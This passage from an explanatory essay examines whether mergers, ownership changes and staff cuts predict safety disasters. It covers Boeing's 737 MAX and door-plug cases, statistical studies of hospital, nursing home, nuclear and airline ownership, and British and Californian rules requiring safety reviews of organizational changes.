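In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, near Seattle, emailed the head of the 737 program that "all my internal warning bells are going off." He was worried that tired workers and schedule pressure were causing defects, and he wanted to stop the production line. He later testified that the program head replied that the military, where Pierson used to work, was not a profit-making organization. The email dates from before the crashes, but the account of the reply comes from Pierson's memory. Neither concerns the design of MCAS, which Boeing had settled two years earlier.

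### Airbus, training costs and delegated certification

The House committee's report has far more evidence about pressures that began in 2010. That December Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its main competitor to the 737. Airbus promised that the plane's engines would save up to 15 percent on fuel. James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner division, told employees the next month that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and that a new small airplane was probably the right answer. In the spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, called to say it was about to order hundreds of Airbus jets. By August 2011 Boeing had launched the MAX. An industry analyst estimated that it would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new airplane.

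Fourteen years after the merger, the head of Boeing's airliner division still favored a new airplane, which suggests that the merger had not made the company unwilling to invest in new airplanes. The threat of losing a customer better explains the sudden change of plan.

The decision to keep the 737 then shaped MCAS, because avoiding simulator training became a design objective. Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and Boeing had agreed to take at least $1 million off the price of every MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required that training. The discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, including the planes Southwest had options to buy.

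In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might require more certification work and training. In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to push the nose down at low speed. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

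Schedule and cost pressure were visible throughout the 737 MAX program. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the airplane's electronics. In 2013 it rejected an engineer's proposal for a backup calculation of airspeed, partly because of the cost and partly because the change might have led to simulator training for pilots.

The FAA does much of its certification work through "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf. In 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design. Four representatives knew that Boeing's test pilot had responded slowly to MCAS in the simulator and had found the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA.

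Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives in November 2016. Of those who answered, 39 percent had experienced "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it, but 90 percent said they were comfortable raising the subject with their managers. The survey is valuable because Boeing ran it before the crashes and asked the people whose independence mattered most. But it has no equivalent from 1996, so it can't show that the merger made the pressure worse.

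The FAA had used company engineers in this way for decades, but in 2009, nine years before the first crash, it gave Boeing a broader authorization to manage them itself. This was also a structural change, and it looks much like the arrangement Hopkins warns about, in which safety staff depend on the managers whose work they check. It came from a national policy that also covered other manufacturers. After the first crash, a draft FAA review found that Boeing had followed the rules when it certified the MAX, so some of the weakness was in the rules.

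### Testing the merger explanation

Boeing was in a serious dispute over the 737's safety before the merger. A 737 crashed at Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people, and another crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, killing 132. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) eventually concluded that a jammed valve had most likely moved the rudder opposite to the way the pilots intended. Boeing had argued that the pilots' actions could explain the Pittsburgh crash. The MCAS accidents also involved a fault in one small part that moved a control surface against the pilots' commands, and Boeing again pointed to the crew. Boeing had designed the 737's rudder system in the 1960s, when engineers were firmly in charge.

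People who blame the merger can fairly reply that the cases differ in what Boeing knew. The valve failed very rarely and left almost no trace, and the NTSB took more than four years to reach its conclusion about the Pittsburgh crash. With MCAS, someone at Boeing asked about the fatal weakness three years in advance. This difference supports a claim about how Boeing handled engineers' questions in 2015, which is narrower than the claim that the merger ended a golden age of safety.

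Boeing had also updated the 737 to save money before the merger. In 1993 it responded to an earlier Airbus model with the 737 Next Generation, which, like the MAX, was kept similar enough to its predecessors that pilots needed little retraining. Boeing built thousands of these after the merger, and they have a good safety record. The 787, the first all-new airliner that the merged company developed and the one it outsourced most, had not had a fatal accident by the time of the MAX crashes. If the merger had made Boeing's designs generally dangerous, the problems should have appeared first in the 787.

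Critics would answer that the effects of the merger did show before the 737 MAX. Fires in the 787's lithium-ion batteries led regulators to ground it worldwide in January 2013. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the NTSB found flawed safety assumptions by Boeing, and deficiencies that neither the FAA nor the authorized representatives had caught. Much the same happened with MCAS. Critics would also answer that 21 years gave the new management few chances to fail, because Boeing starts a major airliner program only once every several years and then takes most of a decade to finish it.

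That answer makes the delay plausible, but it does not connect the merger to the single sensor. An earlier version of MCAS, which Boeing put on a military tanker, used two sensors. Both airplanes came from the same company with the same history, so something closer to the MAX program must explain the difference.

Share buybacks are another suggested link. The economist William Lazonick calculated that Boeing spent $43.1 billion buying its own shares between 2013 and 2019, enough to develop four new airplanes at the estimated $10 billion each. He argued that this may have left too little for testing and safety analysis. But those buybacks don't explain the decision to update the 737, because Boeing made it in 2011. They also don't explain why MCAS used only one sensor, because the MAX already had two and Boeing saved nothing on a second. The buybacks are better evidence that Boeing could have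 afforded more testing if its executives had wanted it.

Airbus is a rough comparison. It became a single company in 2001, after its main French, German and Spanish owners merged, and it too put new engines on an old design, the A320. Nothing like the two MAX crashes has happened to the resulting A320neo. This shows that a large merger followed by a cheap update does not always lead to such crashes, but Airbus is only one competitor, and broader studies of mergers and safety are more informative.

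The best reply from defenders of the cultural explanation is that it is compatible with the competitive one. Any manufacturer in Boeing's position would have felt pressure to match Airbus, and culture would affect what its engineers could insist on under that pressure. Stonecipher said that he meant to change the culture, and outside researchers described employees' fear of speaking up before the MAX existed. The merger therefore quite likely changed Boeing's priorities. How much that change contributed to the design of MCAS is unknown, and the contract with Southwest and the certification arrangements explain more of the details.

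### The door plug and the changes since 2024

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's Renton factory had opened the panel, called a door plug, so that others could repair faulty rivets, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. The NTSB attributed the accident to Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight.

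Outsourcing's role is easier to see in this accident than in the MAX crashes. Spirit AeroSystems, which built the fuselage and installed the faulty rivets, was a Boeing plant in Wichita, Kansas, until Boeing sold it in 2005. Hart-Smith had warned that outsourced sections would arrive needing repairs, which workers would have to do out of sequence. However, the missing bolts were Boeing's own mistake, which owning the Wichita plant would not have prevented.

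A panel of outside experts was already reviewing Boeing's safety culture when the door plug blew out (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in 'Boeing's Safety Journey'*). Congress had ordered the review in 2020. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted seven surveys, according to The Air Current. In February 2024 it reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and workers, and found that employees who checked airplanes doubted they could raise problems without retaliation (Koenig 2024, Associated Press). Boeing had reorganized the management of its authorized representatives to protect them, but the panel thought managers could still punish them through pay or layoff rankings. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024) quotes that finding, along with criticism that pilots had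 too little say in design.

The panel also found that Boeing changed its safety training and procedures so often that employees were confused. After the crashes, Boeing created a safety committee on its board, set up a new safety organization and made its engineers report to the chief engineer. Each change was reasonable, but people on the factory floor found the combination of new and older procedures hard to follow. The panel's review started with 2009, so it can't show whether the merger caused any of this. The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of them addressed to Boeing alone (FAA, *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024).

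Boeing has since reversed some of the changes that critics blamed. Kelly Ortberg, who became chief executive in August 2024, chose to work from Seattle. The official headquarters stayed in Arlington, Virginia, where Boeing had moved it from Chicago in 2022. In December 2025 Boeing completed its purchase of Spirit AeroSystems, which brought the Wichita plant back into the company after 20 years. Anyone who counts mergers and moves as danger signs would have to count these reversals as well.

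The FAA has become more confident in Boeing. In late 2025 it let Boeing raise 737 production from 38 to 42 a month and resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, a task the FAA had taken away after the crashes. In January 2026 Boeing reported delivering 600 airliners in 2025, up from 348 in 2024. These figures show that its factories are working better, which probably means fewer defects and less rework, but Boeing also delivered a record number of airplanes in 2018.

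There is less evidence about the culture. In an employee survey reported by Airways, 67 percent were proud to work at Boeing but only 42 percent had confidence in senior leaders, and some still found it hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation. These are the right questions to ask, but a single survey can't show whether trust is rising or falling. By December 2026 Boeing had owned the Wichita plant again for only a year, and Ortberg had been in charge for a little over two years. If culture takes as long to change as the merger's critics say, it is too early to know whether the reversals have worked.

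## Statistical studies of mergers, ownership changes and cuts across many organizations

The Columbia, Deepwater Horizon and 737 MAX cases are well known because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organizations merge or cut staff without harm. Even a large collection of disasters shows only how common a change was in organizations that had disasters. To find out whether the change is a useful warning, researchers also have to count how often it happened in organizations that stayed safe.

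### Why common changes make weak warnings

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organizations, 50 have a disaster within ten years, a base rate of 5 percent. If 90 percent of those 50 went through a major reorganization before the disaster, and 70 percent of the other 950 also went through one, then 45 of the organizations that reorganized had a disaster and 665 did not. The disaster rate among those 710 is about 6.3 percent. Learning that an organization has reorganized should therefore raise its estimated chance of a disaster only from 5 to about 6.3 percent.

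A narrower sign can be a much better predictor of disaster. Suppose 60 percent of the organizations that had a disaster, but only 10 percent of the others, had made their safety inspectors report to the managers whose work they inspected.

| | Major reorganization | Inspectors moved under the managers they check |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 50 with a disaster | 45 | 30 |
| Among the 950 without one | 665 | 95 |
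| Chance of disaster if the sign is present | 6.3% | 24% |
| Chance of disaster if the sign is absent | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.3 | 6 |

The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a sign appears before disasters divided by its rate in organizations without them. It is 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, for the reorganization and 60 ÷ 10, or 6, for the narrower sign. Multiplying the earlier odds of a disaster by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, a 5 percent chance is odds of 1 to 19. The narrower sign changes those odds to 6 to 19, which is 6 out of 25, or 24 percent.

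Reorganizations came before 90 percent of the 50 disasters and a change in inspectors' reporting lines before only 60 percent, so anyone who studied only the disasters would wrongly choose reorganizations as the better warning sign.

The example also shows that a change can be dangerous and still be a poor warning sign. Organizations that reorganized had disasters almost four times as often as those that did not (6.3 against 1.7 percent). But so many reorganized that knowing an organization had done so is little help in predicting a disaster. Knowing that an organization had not reorganized would be more informative, but this was true of only 29 percent of them.

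### Mergers and new owners in health care

Percentages have to come from studies that follow many organizations, and most of the large ones are about American health care. Hospitals and nursing homes change owners often, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, records what happens to their patients.

The usual method is difference-in-differences. If the death rate falls from 10 to 8 percent at hospitals that merge, and from 10 to 9 percent at similar hospitals that don't, researchers attribute a fall of one percentage point to the merger. This works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the mergers.

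*Changes in Quality of Care after Hospital Mergers and Acquisitions* (Beaulieu, Dafny and colleagues, 2020) used this method to study hospitals that another hospital or chain had bought. By the third year after the sale, the share of patients who died within 30 days of admission had barely changed relative to other hospitals. The estimate was a fall of 0.03 percentage points, and the data were compatible with anything from a fall of 0.20 to a rise of 0.14. Patients rated their care somewhat worse, enough to move an average hospital from the 50th to the 41st percentile. Most of this decline came from hospitals whose buyers already had low ratings.

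The purchased hospitals also got better at following recommended treatments, but nearly all of that improvement came before they were sold. Someone who studied a single hospital could easily have credited the new owner with it.

Mergers of rural hospitals may have saved lives. *Quality of Care Before and After Mergers and Acquisitions of Rural Hospitals* (Jiang, Fingar and colleagues, 2021) found that deaths from six common conditions fell more at hospitals that merged than at those that stayed independent. Heart attack deaths fell from 9.4 to 5.0 percent of cases at the merged hospitals and from 7.9 to 6.3 percent at the others. Rural hospitals are often short of money and specialists, which a larger owner may provide. A systematic review, *Impact of hospital mergers*, found both increases and decreases in heart attack and stroke deaths, most of which could have been due to chance.

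The results are worse when the buyer is a private equity firm. These firms buy companies largely with borrowed money, which the company usually has to repay, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied short-stay nursing home patients, who had usually just had a hospital procedure. In a simple comparison, deaths during the stay and the next 90 days rose by about 2 percent after private equity firms bought the homes.

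That comparison probably hides some of the harm, because the homes admitted healthier patients after the sale. Gupta and colleagues addressed this by using how close each patient lived to a private equity home. People tend to choose a nursing home nearby, but this distance had no visible connection with how sick they were. This method gave an estimated 11 percent rise in deaths. The result held for the largest chains, which stayed the same size throughout the study, so the growth of chains through mergers can't explain it.

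Long-term residents also did worse after private equity firms bought their homes. Braun, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Private Equity Investment in US Nursing Homes With the Quality*, found that avoidable emergency visits rose 11.1 percent and avoidable hospital stays 8.7 percent, compared with other for-profit homes. Braun, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Performance of Private Equity–Owned US Nursing Homes During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, compared homes at one time, not before and after a sale. They found no significant difference in deaths between private equity homes and others during the pandemic, although the private equity homes were less likely to have a week's supply of masks and gowns.

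Evidence on private equity ownership of hospitals conflicts. Miller, in *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*, describes a 2025 study led by Sneha Kannan of the University of Pittsburgh. After private equity firms bought hospitals, deaths in their emergency departments rose by seven per 10,000 visits, from a starting rate of 52. The buyers had generally chosen financially healthy hospitals, so earlier money trouble is unlikely to explain the increase. But Cerullo, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Association Between Hospital Private Equity Acquisition and Outcomes of Acute Medical Conditions*, found fewer deaths from heart attacks after such purchases and no clear change for four other conditions.

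The results may differ partly because more than half of the purchased hospitals in Cerullo and colleagues' study came from one deal, the 2006 buyout of the hospital chain HCA. Without those hospitals, the fall in heart attack deaths was smaller and no longer statistically significant. Kannan's data start in 2009, after that deal.

| Study | Change | Sites that changed | Other sites | Result relative to the other sites |
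|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaulieu and colleagues | Hospital purchases, 2009–2013 | 246 | 1,986 | No significant change in deaths |
| Jiang and colleagues | Rural hospital mergers, 2009–2016 | 172 | 266 | Deaths down 0.44 points after one year and 0.76 after five |
| Cerullo and colleagues | Private equity hospital purchases, 2003–2015 | 257 | 3,302 | Heart attack deaths within 30 days down 1.4 points |
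| Kannan's study, in Miller | Private equity hospital purchases | 49 | 293 | Emergency department deaths up 13 percent |
| Gupta and colleagues | Private equity nursing home purchases, 2000–2017 | 1,674 | about 10,700 | Deaths up 11 percent |
| Braun and colleagues | Private equity nursing home purchases, 2013–2017 | 302 | 9,562 | Avoidable hospital stays up 8.7 percent |

Private equity ownership doesn't harm patients in every setting. *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations* (Dixit, Philips and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful change in hospital stays after firms bought primary care practices. But a review of 55 studies in eight countries found mostly mixed or adverse effects, according to *A quiet gap*, an article on private equity in primary care.

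### New owners without more harm

Nuclear power is more like oil drilling and spaceflight than hospital care is, because its worst accidents are rare and very large. From the late 1990s, electric utilities sold about half of America's commercial reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Critics expected the new owners to spend less on safety.

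Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that changed owners with those that didn't and found that safety had improved at the reactors that changed owners. In an article about the research, Hausman lists fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power, fewer serious enforcement actions and less radiation exposure for workers. The plants also produced considerably more electricity. Hausman's explanation is that an independent owner loses a lot of money whenever a reactor is shut down, so it has good reason to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

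Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. They found a much smaller improvement. For emergency shutdowns, the improvement was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Together, the two studies give no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, and only weak evidence that the sales made them safer.

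Hausman warns that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and that it may not apply to a plant near the end of its life, whose owner has little future profit to protect. BP's managers at Texas City often moved on within a year or two, so they also had little stake in the plant's future.

Private equity buyouts outside health care also look safer than their reputation suggests. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied buyouts of publicly traded American companies between 1997 and 2007. It matched each workplace with up to five others of similar size in the same industry and compared the four years before the buyout with the four years after. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1 to 15.0 percent more at the purchased companies than at the matched workplaces. The drop began in the second year and lasted through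 the fourth.

Unannounced federal inspections also became 22 to 29 percent less likely to find serious violations, which suggests that the drop in injuries was not just a drop in reporting. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information and watched operations more closely. Injuries fell less when the company got a new chief executive, but that is not enough to show that the change made anyone less safe. There was no clear pattern after buyouts of companies that were already private.

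### Profits and debt

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) tested the common expectation that companies losing money cut corners, using data on 35 American airlines from 1957 to 1986. An increase of 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) in operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

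The connection was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years. That makes it less likely that the connection exists only because some airlines have managers who are better at both profits and safety. The effect seemed largest at small airlines, and she found no clear effect at the largest ones, which the Federal Aviation Administration may watch more closely. The accident rate did not rise after the government deregulated the industry in 1978, although critics had worried that it would.

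In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, Brigham Young University reports. For every 10 percent that profits were above or below the target, an accident became 7 percent less likely. Perhaps managers who are just short of a target are more tempted to save a little on safety than managers who have no hope of reaching it. Rose and Madsen could both be right, because Rose measured the level of profit and Madsen measured its distance from a target. Poor finances alone would then be an unreliable warning; the Texas City refinery, for example, exploded a few months after its most profitable year.

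Debt seems somewhat more consistently linked to worse outcomes. Gupta and colleagues found that quality fell most at the nursing homes with the largest financial liabilities, and Cohn and colleagues found that injuries fell less after buyouts that used more borrowed money. Cohn's result is less certain because his team had debt figures for only some of the companies.

### Staff cuts

Downsizing usually happens alongside other changes, which makes its effect hard to isolate. In Kannan's study, the purchased hospitals cut their full-time staff by an average of 11.6 percent compared with the other hospitals. They cut salary spending by 18 percent in emergency departments and by 16 percent in intensive care. The researchers think the cuts probably caused the extra deaths in emergency departments.

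This explanation does not easily fit intensive care, where deaths did not rise significantly even though the cuts were nearly as deep, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The hospitals began transferring more patients elsewhere, especially the sicker ones, which may have protected some of them. If so, the same cut can be deadly in one department and much less so in another that can send work elsewhere.

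The nursing home evidence is more detailed about which jobs matter. After private equity purchases, nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3 percent fewer hours per patient, while the number of registered nurses, who handle the more medical work, rose. The rise in deaths was mainly among lower-risk patients, and the homes seem to have maintained their care of the sickest ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the cut in assistants' hours caused the additional deaths, though Gupta and colleagues offer that only as a possible explanation.

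Cohn and colleagues also found job cuts after buyouts, but the cuts were concentrated in workplaces with few injuries. They suspect that many of the lost jobs were in back offices. Injuries at the purchased companies fell despite the cuts. The total number of jobs lost was therefore a poor indicator of harm, as it was at NASA.

In these studies, cuts to the people who directly protect others have the most consistent connection with worse results, especially under an owner with a lot of debt and a short time to make a profit. Mergers alone have almost no connection with worse results. But even the stronger effects would be weak warnings. If an uncommon change raised the chance of a disaster by 13 percent, as private equity purchases did for deaths in emergency departments, its likelihood ratio would be about 1.13, and seeing it would raise a 5 percent chance of disaster to 5.6 percent.

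### Whether injuries and patient deaths can stand in for catastrophes

Researchers study injuries and patient deaths because they happen often enough to analyze statistically. Injury rates are the worse proxy for catastrophic risk, as they were at Texas City. Cohn and colleagues note that the most common causes of workplace injuries in the United States are contact with objects, falls and overexertion. Closer supervision can reduce all three even if nobody tests safety equipment such as relief valves.

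Patient deaths are a better measure because hospitals exist to prevent them. But they mostly happen one at a time, and an understaffed emergency department can have an extra death on any night, whereas a large industrial accident usually requires several defenses to fail together. Death rates may therefore rise soon after a staff shortage begins, while a safeguard needed once in ten years could decay without affecting any such figure.

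Hausman's nuclear measures come closer to capturing the risk of a severe accident, because an unplanned shutdown or a fire could be the first step toward one, but they don't show whether the backup systems would have worked. Hausman acknowledges that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that researchers only presume it rises and falls with smaller events.

Rose's study of airlines partly tests that presumption. The airlines averaged 1.35 accidents a year, of which 0.17 were fatal. Rose argued that fatal and nonfatal accidents probably have the same underlying causes. When she analyzed fatal accidents alone, higher profits were again associated with fewer accidents, and the estimated effect was larger but much less precise. This modestly supports using smaller accidents as a substitute. However, the General Accounting Office (GAO) noted in 1988 that accidents were too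 rare to show any statistically significant difference between similar airlines.

Counts of still smaller events depend on someone reporting them. Rose found that international flights had only 1 to 5 percent as many reported incidents as comparable domestic flights, probably in part because the authorities were less able to detect when airlines failed to report. She also thought that careful airlines might report a larger share of their incidents. A rise in reports after a reorganization could therefore mean either that safety is getting worse or that people have become more willing to report incidents.

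Counting catastrophes would take far too long to show whether ownership changes make them more likely. Suppose 50 reactors change owners and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a severe accident every year. If the sales triple that risk, the chance that none of the reactors has a severe accident in the next ten years is 86 percent (0.9997⁵⁰⁰), compared with 95 percent without the increase. Ten years without an accident would therefore hardly show whether the sales had raised the risk.

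The hospital studies and the buyout study also follow organizations for only three to five years after a change. That is long enough to detect harm from having fewer nurses, but Boeing's merger came 21 years before the first 737 MAX crash, and theories of slow drift predict several years without visible harm. The finding that hospital mergers did not raise death rates within three years is therefore evidence against quick damage but provides little evidence about slow damage. A comparison group for longer studies would be hard to find, because few large organizations go 20 years without a merger, a deep cut or a new chief executive.

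## Rules that require a safety review of organizational changes

A company can examine a particular reorganization before making it, even if statistics can't show how dangerous reorganizations are in general. It can list who does each safety task now and ask who will do it afterwards. Regulators in some hazardous industries require this kind of review.

Management of change is a formal review of how a planned change would affect safety. The method comes from engineering, and chemical plants use it before they install different equipment or alter a process. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, wrote in *Management of Safety and Health During Organizational Change* (1998) that plants understood reviews of technical changes well, but that reviews of organizational changes were less developed and less common.

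By then British investigators had examined a fatal accident that followed a reorganization without a safety review. In 1992 fires at the Hickson & Welch chemical works in Castleford, England, killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge. The recent reorganization had left inexperienced team leaders to organize the cleaning and report to an overworked area manager.

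### How a review works

The hypothetical chemical company that cut its engineering staff by a quarter and put its inspectors under plant managers would have had to do a lot of work before making either change.

A safety review would start by recording who helps to control the hazard and what they do. Contra Costa Health's *Management of Organizational Changes* (2011), which advises plants in a California county with several oil refineries, warns that job descriptions are a poor guide to this. The county asks for lists of tasks, including any extra ones people have taken on. An engineer hired to design pipework may also be the person who notices that a valve test is overdue.

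Next, someone traces each task from the old organization to the new one, as Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) recommends in its 2003 information sheet *Organisational change and major accident hazards*. The mapping covers both daily work and emergency duties, and includes the skills and hours each task needs. It may show that nobody will be testing the valve, or that one person will have two urgent jobs at the same time. Some useful knowledge isn't written down, so the company also has to talk to the people who are leaving.

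The company then grades the change to decide how closely to examine it. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), wants the grade to reflect the harm the change could do if the company planned it or carried it out badly (*Organisational change*, 2024). Otherwise a manager could call a change minor because thorough retraining was promised, and so avoid the scrutiny that would have tested that promise. ONR also warns against "salami slicing", or dividing a major change into small ones that each look harmless.

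The assessment concentrates on abnormal conditions. Suppose a pressure surge creates 12 minutes of work at the valves and the operators have five minutes to do it. Three operators could finish in four minutes, but two would need six. Two might easily manage normal operation, which is why HSE tells companies not to base staffing on it alone. Contra Costa Health suggests timing such tasks, and gives the example of an operator who has to run up to the fifth deck to turn a valve, down to the first for another, and back up to the fifth. HSE also recommends that independent experts challenge the plan, because enthusiasm or budget pressure can make it hard for the planners to be objective.

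If the company goes ahead, it should make the change in stages. Even a plan to reduce staff usually creates more work at first, since people have to train and write new procedures while still doing their old jobs. HSE therefore tells companies not to cut staff until they have completed the safety actions identified in the assessment. The Chemical Manufacturers Association suggests a final readiness check, like the one a plant makes before starting new equipment. ONR wants companies to be able to reverse a change where possible, though that is difficult once an experienced team has left.

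After the change, the company checks whether the new arrangement is working, using measures such as overtime and the maintenance backlog. It needs to start tracking these before the change so that it has a baseline. Boeing's 2016 survey of the employees who did certification work for the FAA had none. HSE warns that effects may take six months to a year to appear, and it tells companies to schedule later reviews for this reason. A review after a year could detect exhaustion in a maintenance crew. It would probably miss the gradual drift that Rasmussen described, and it would come long before most of the accidents with lead times of ten years or more.

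### British rules

HSE's sheet is advice, but companies that follow it will meet their general legal duties. It covers oil, gas, chemical, railway and nuclear operators. The changes it lists include mergers, outsourcing, downsizing, new reporting relationships and the replacement of key staff. Although it focuses on individual sites, it also applies to decisions at headquarters that affect them. The most hazardous chemical sites have a further duty to revise the safety report they give regulators if a reorganization could significantly affect how they control major accidents. HSE continues to list the sheet as core guidance for major-hazard chemical sites, on a page called HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?*

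Nuclear operators face a stricter rule. They need a license to operate, and breaking one of its conditions is an offense. Condition 36, set out in ONR's *LC 36*, requires them to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely and to control any change in structure or resources that may affect safety. They must grade each change and document why it is safe. ONR can order an operator to halt a change and not resume it without ONR's consent.

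The condition applies at headquarters as well as at the reactor. ONR expects operators to review changes to their boards and executive teams, and to consider decisions by a parent company. Replacing one person with another in the same job doesn't have to trigger a review, but several replacements in one area should. A new chief executive might therefore not require a review, but one who replaced half the management team would.

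Outsiders cannot easily tell how many reorganizations the condition has delayed or altered, because ONR expects operators to discuss large changes with it early, and an operator can drop a doubtful plan without a formal order. Inspectors also pick changes from the operator's register and check whether the operator did what it promised. They look for indirect signs that money is short, such as long-standing vacancies, late maintenance and unfunded safety improvements.

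### Refinery rules in California

Contra Costa County requires a review before a permanent change in staffing or a reorganization in operations, maintenance, health and safety, or emergency response. A change counts as permanent if it lasts more than 90 days. The rule also covers temporary staffing changes to prepare for a strike, and contractors in permanent jobs. The plant must seek the views of employees and their representatives, not just tell them the plan. If managers reject the review team's findings, Contra Costa Health requires clear documentation of the rejection.

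California adopted a statewide refinery rule in 2017, after a 2012 fire at the Chevron refinery in Richmond. Richmond, which is in Contra Costa County, already had its own version of the county's ordinance, and it did not prevent the fire. The fire is weak evidence about whether such reviews work, because it followed a pipe rupture, and a review of staffing changes would not necessarily find a weak pipe.

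The text published by the California Department of Industrial Relations requires a written assessment before a refinery reduces staffing or job grades, changes the length of shifts, or increases employees' responsibilities by 15 percent or more. As in the county rule, the requirement applies only to changes that last more than 90 days. The refinery manager, or someone the manager chooses, must certify that the assessment is accurate.

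These triggers would have required a safety review when BP removed a control room operator at Texas City in 1999 and again when it gave the remaining operator a third unit two years later. If the three units needed equal attention, the second change increased the operator's responsibilities by 50 percent.

Exact thresholds are easier to enforce than a general duty to consider safety, but also easier to avoid. The California rule does not specify whether a refinery must add up successive increases. Two increases of 14 percent would together add 30 percent to someone's duties, though neither would reach the threshold.

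A merger can also alter the risk without changing anyone's job. Philley (2002), in *Potential impacts to process safety management from mergers, acquisitions, downsizing, and re‐engineering*, examined how organizational changes had contributed to several accidents. He warned that a company that buys an older, more dangerous plant takes on the danger immediately, but the money to improve it may come late or not at all. A rule that covers only changes to staffing and duties would not require a review of that purchase.

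The oil industry challenged California's rule in two lawsuits in 2019. Under the settlement, the state proposed amendments in November 2025, explained in the California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025). They would not change the section on organizational changes, but they would affect who takes part in reviews. If a refinery had given proper notice and the union failed to choose a representative, the refinery could go ahead. Refineries also would not have to accept a representative's recommendations. The state held a hearing in January 2026, but by July the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* page still listed no effective date.

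### The Chemical Safety Board's recommendation

Federal rules are less explicit about organizational changes. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required management of change for a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities, but its rule does not mention mergers or staff cuts.

After investigating the Texas City explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) asked OSHA in March 2007 to require reviews of organizational changes that might affect process safety. These included mergers, acquisitions and reorganizations, changes in staffing or experience, and policy changes such as budget cuts. One reason was that only 44 percent of chemical processing companies included organizational changes in their management of change programs, according to a 2002 survey cited in the CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

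OSHA replied that its rule already applied to organizational changes. Its head of enforcement explained this in a March 2009 memo to regional offices, *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009). A plant must review a cut in operators if those who remain can't follow the existing procedures, and a cut in the maintenance budget if it means testing equipment less often. It doesn't have to review changes among corporate or administrative staff whose duties don't relate to operations or maintenance.

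That exception might have covered BP's decision to disband Amoco's central process safety group. A company could argue that such a group was corporate staff and that closing it did not immediately change procedures at any refinery.

The rules also differ in whether they cover the change that Hopkins would worry about most:

| Rule | Legal force | What triggers a review | Would moving inspectors under plant managers trigger one, with no job cuts? |
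|---|---|---|---|
| British guidance for major hazards | Advice on meeting legal duties | Any change that may affect control of the hazard | Yes |
| British nuclear license condition 36 | Binding condition | Any change in structure or resources that may affect safety | Yes |
| Contra Costa County | County ordinance | Changes in staffing or duties, and reorganizations, in safety-related departments | Probably |
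| California refinery rule | State regulation | Fewer or lower-graded staff, different shift lengths, or at least 15 percent more duties | Probably not |
| OSHA's rule, as its 2009 memo interprets it | Federal regulation | Changes that affect a plant's chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures or facilities | Only if it affects one of these, such as inspection procedures |

In July 2013 the board rated OSHA's answer an "unacceptable response". The CSB's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2013) gives two reasons: a memo is much less permanent than an amended rule, and a company that OSHA fined could argue on appeal that the rule had never given it fair warning. An employment lawyer's comment in Fisher Phillips' *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery* supports the second reason. The lawyer bets that fewer than one in ten safety and human resources professionals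 have read the memo. That is a guess, but people planning layoffs are certainly more likely to know about a rule than a memo to regional offices.

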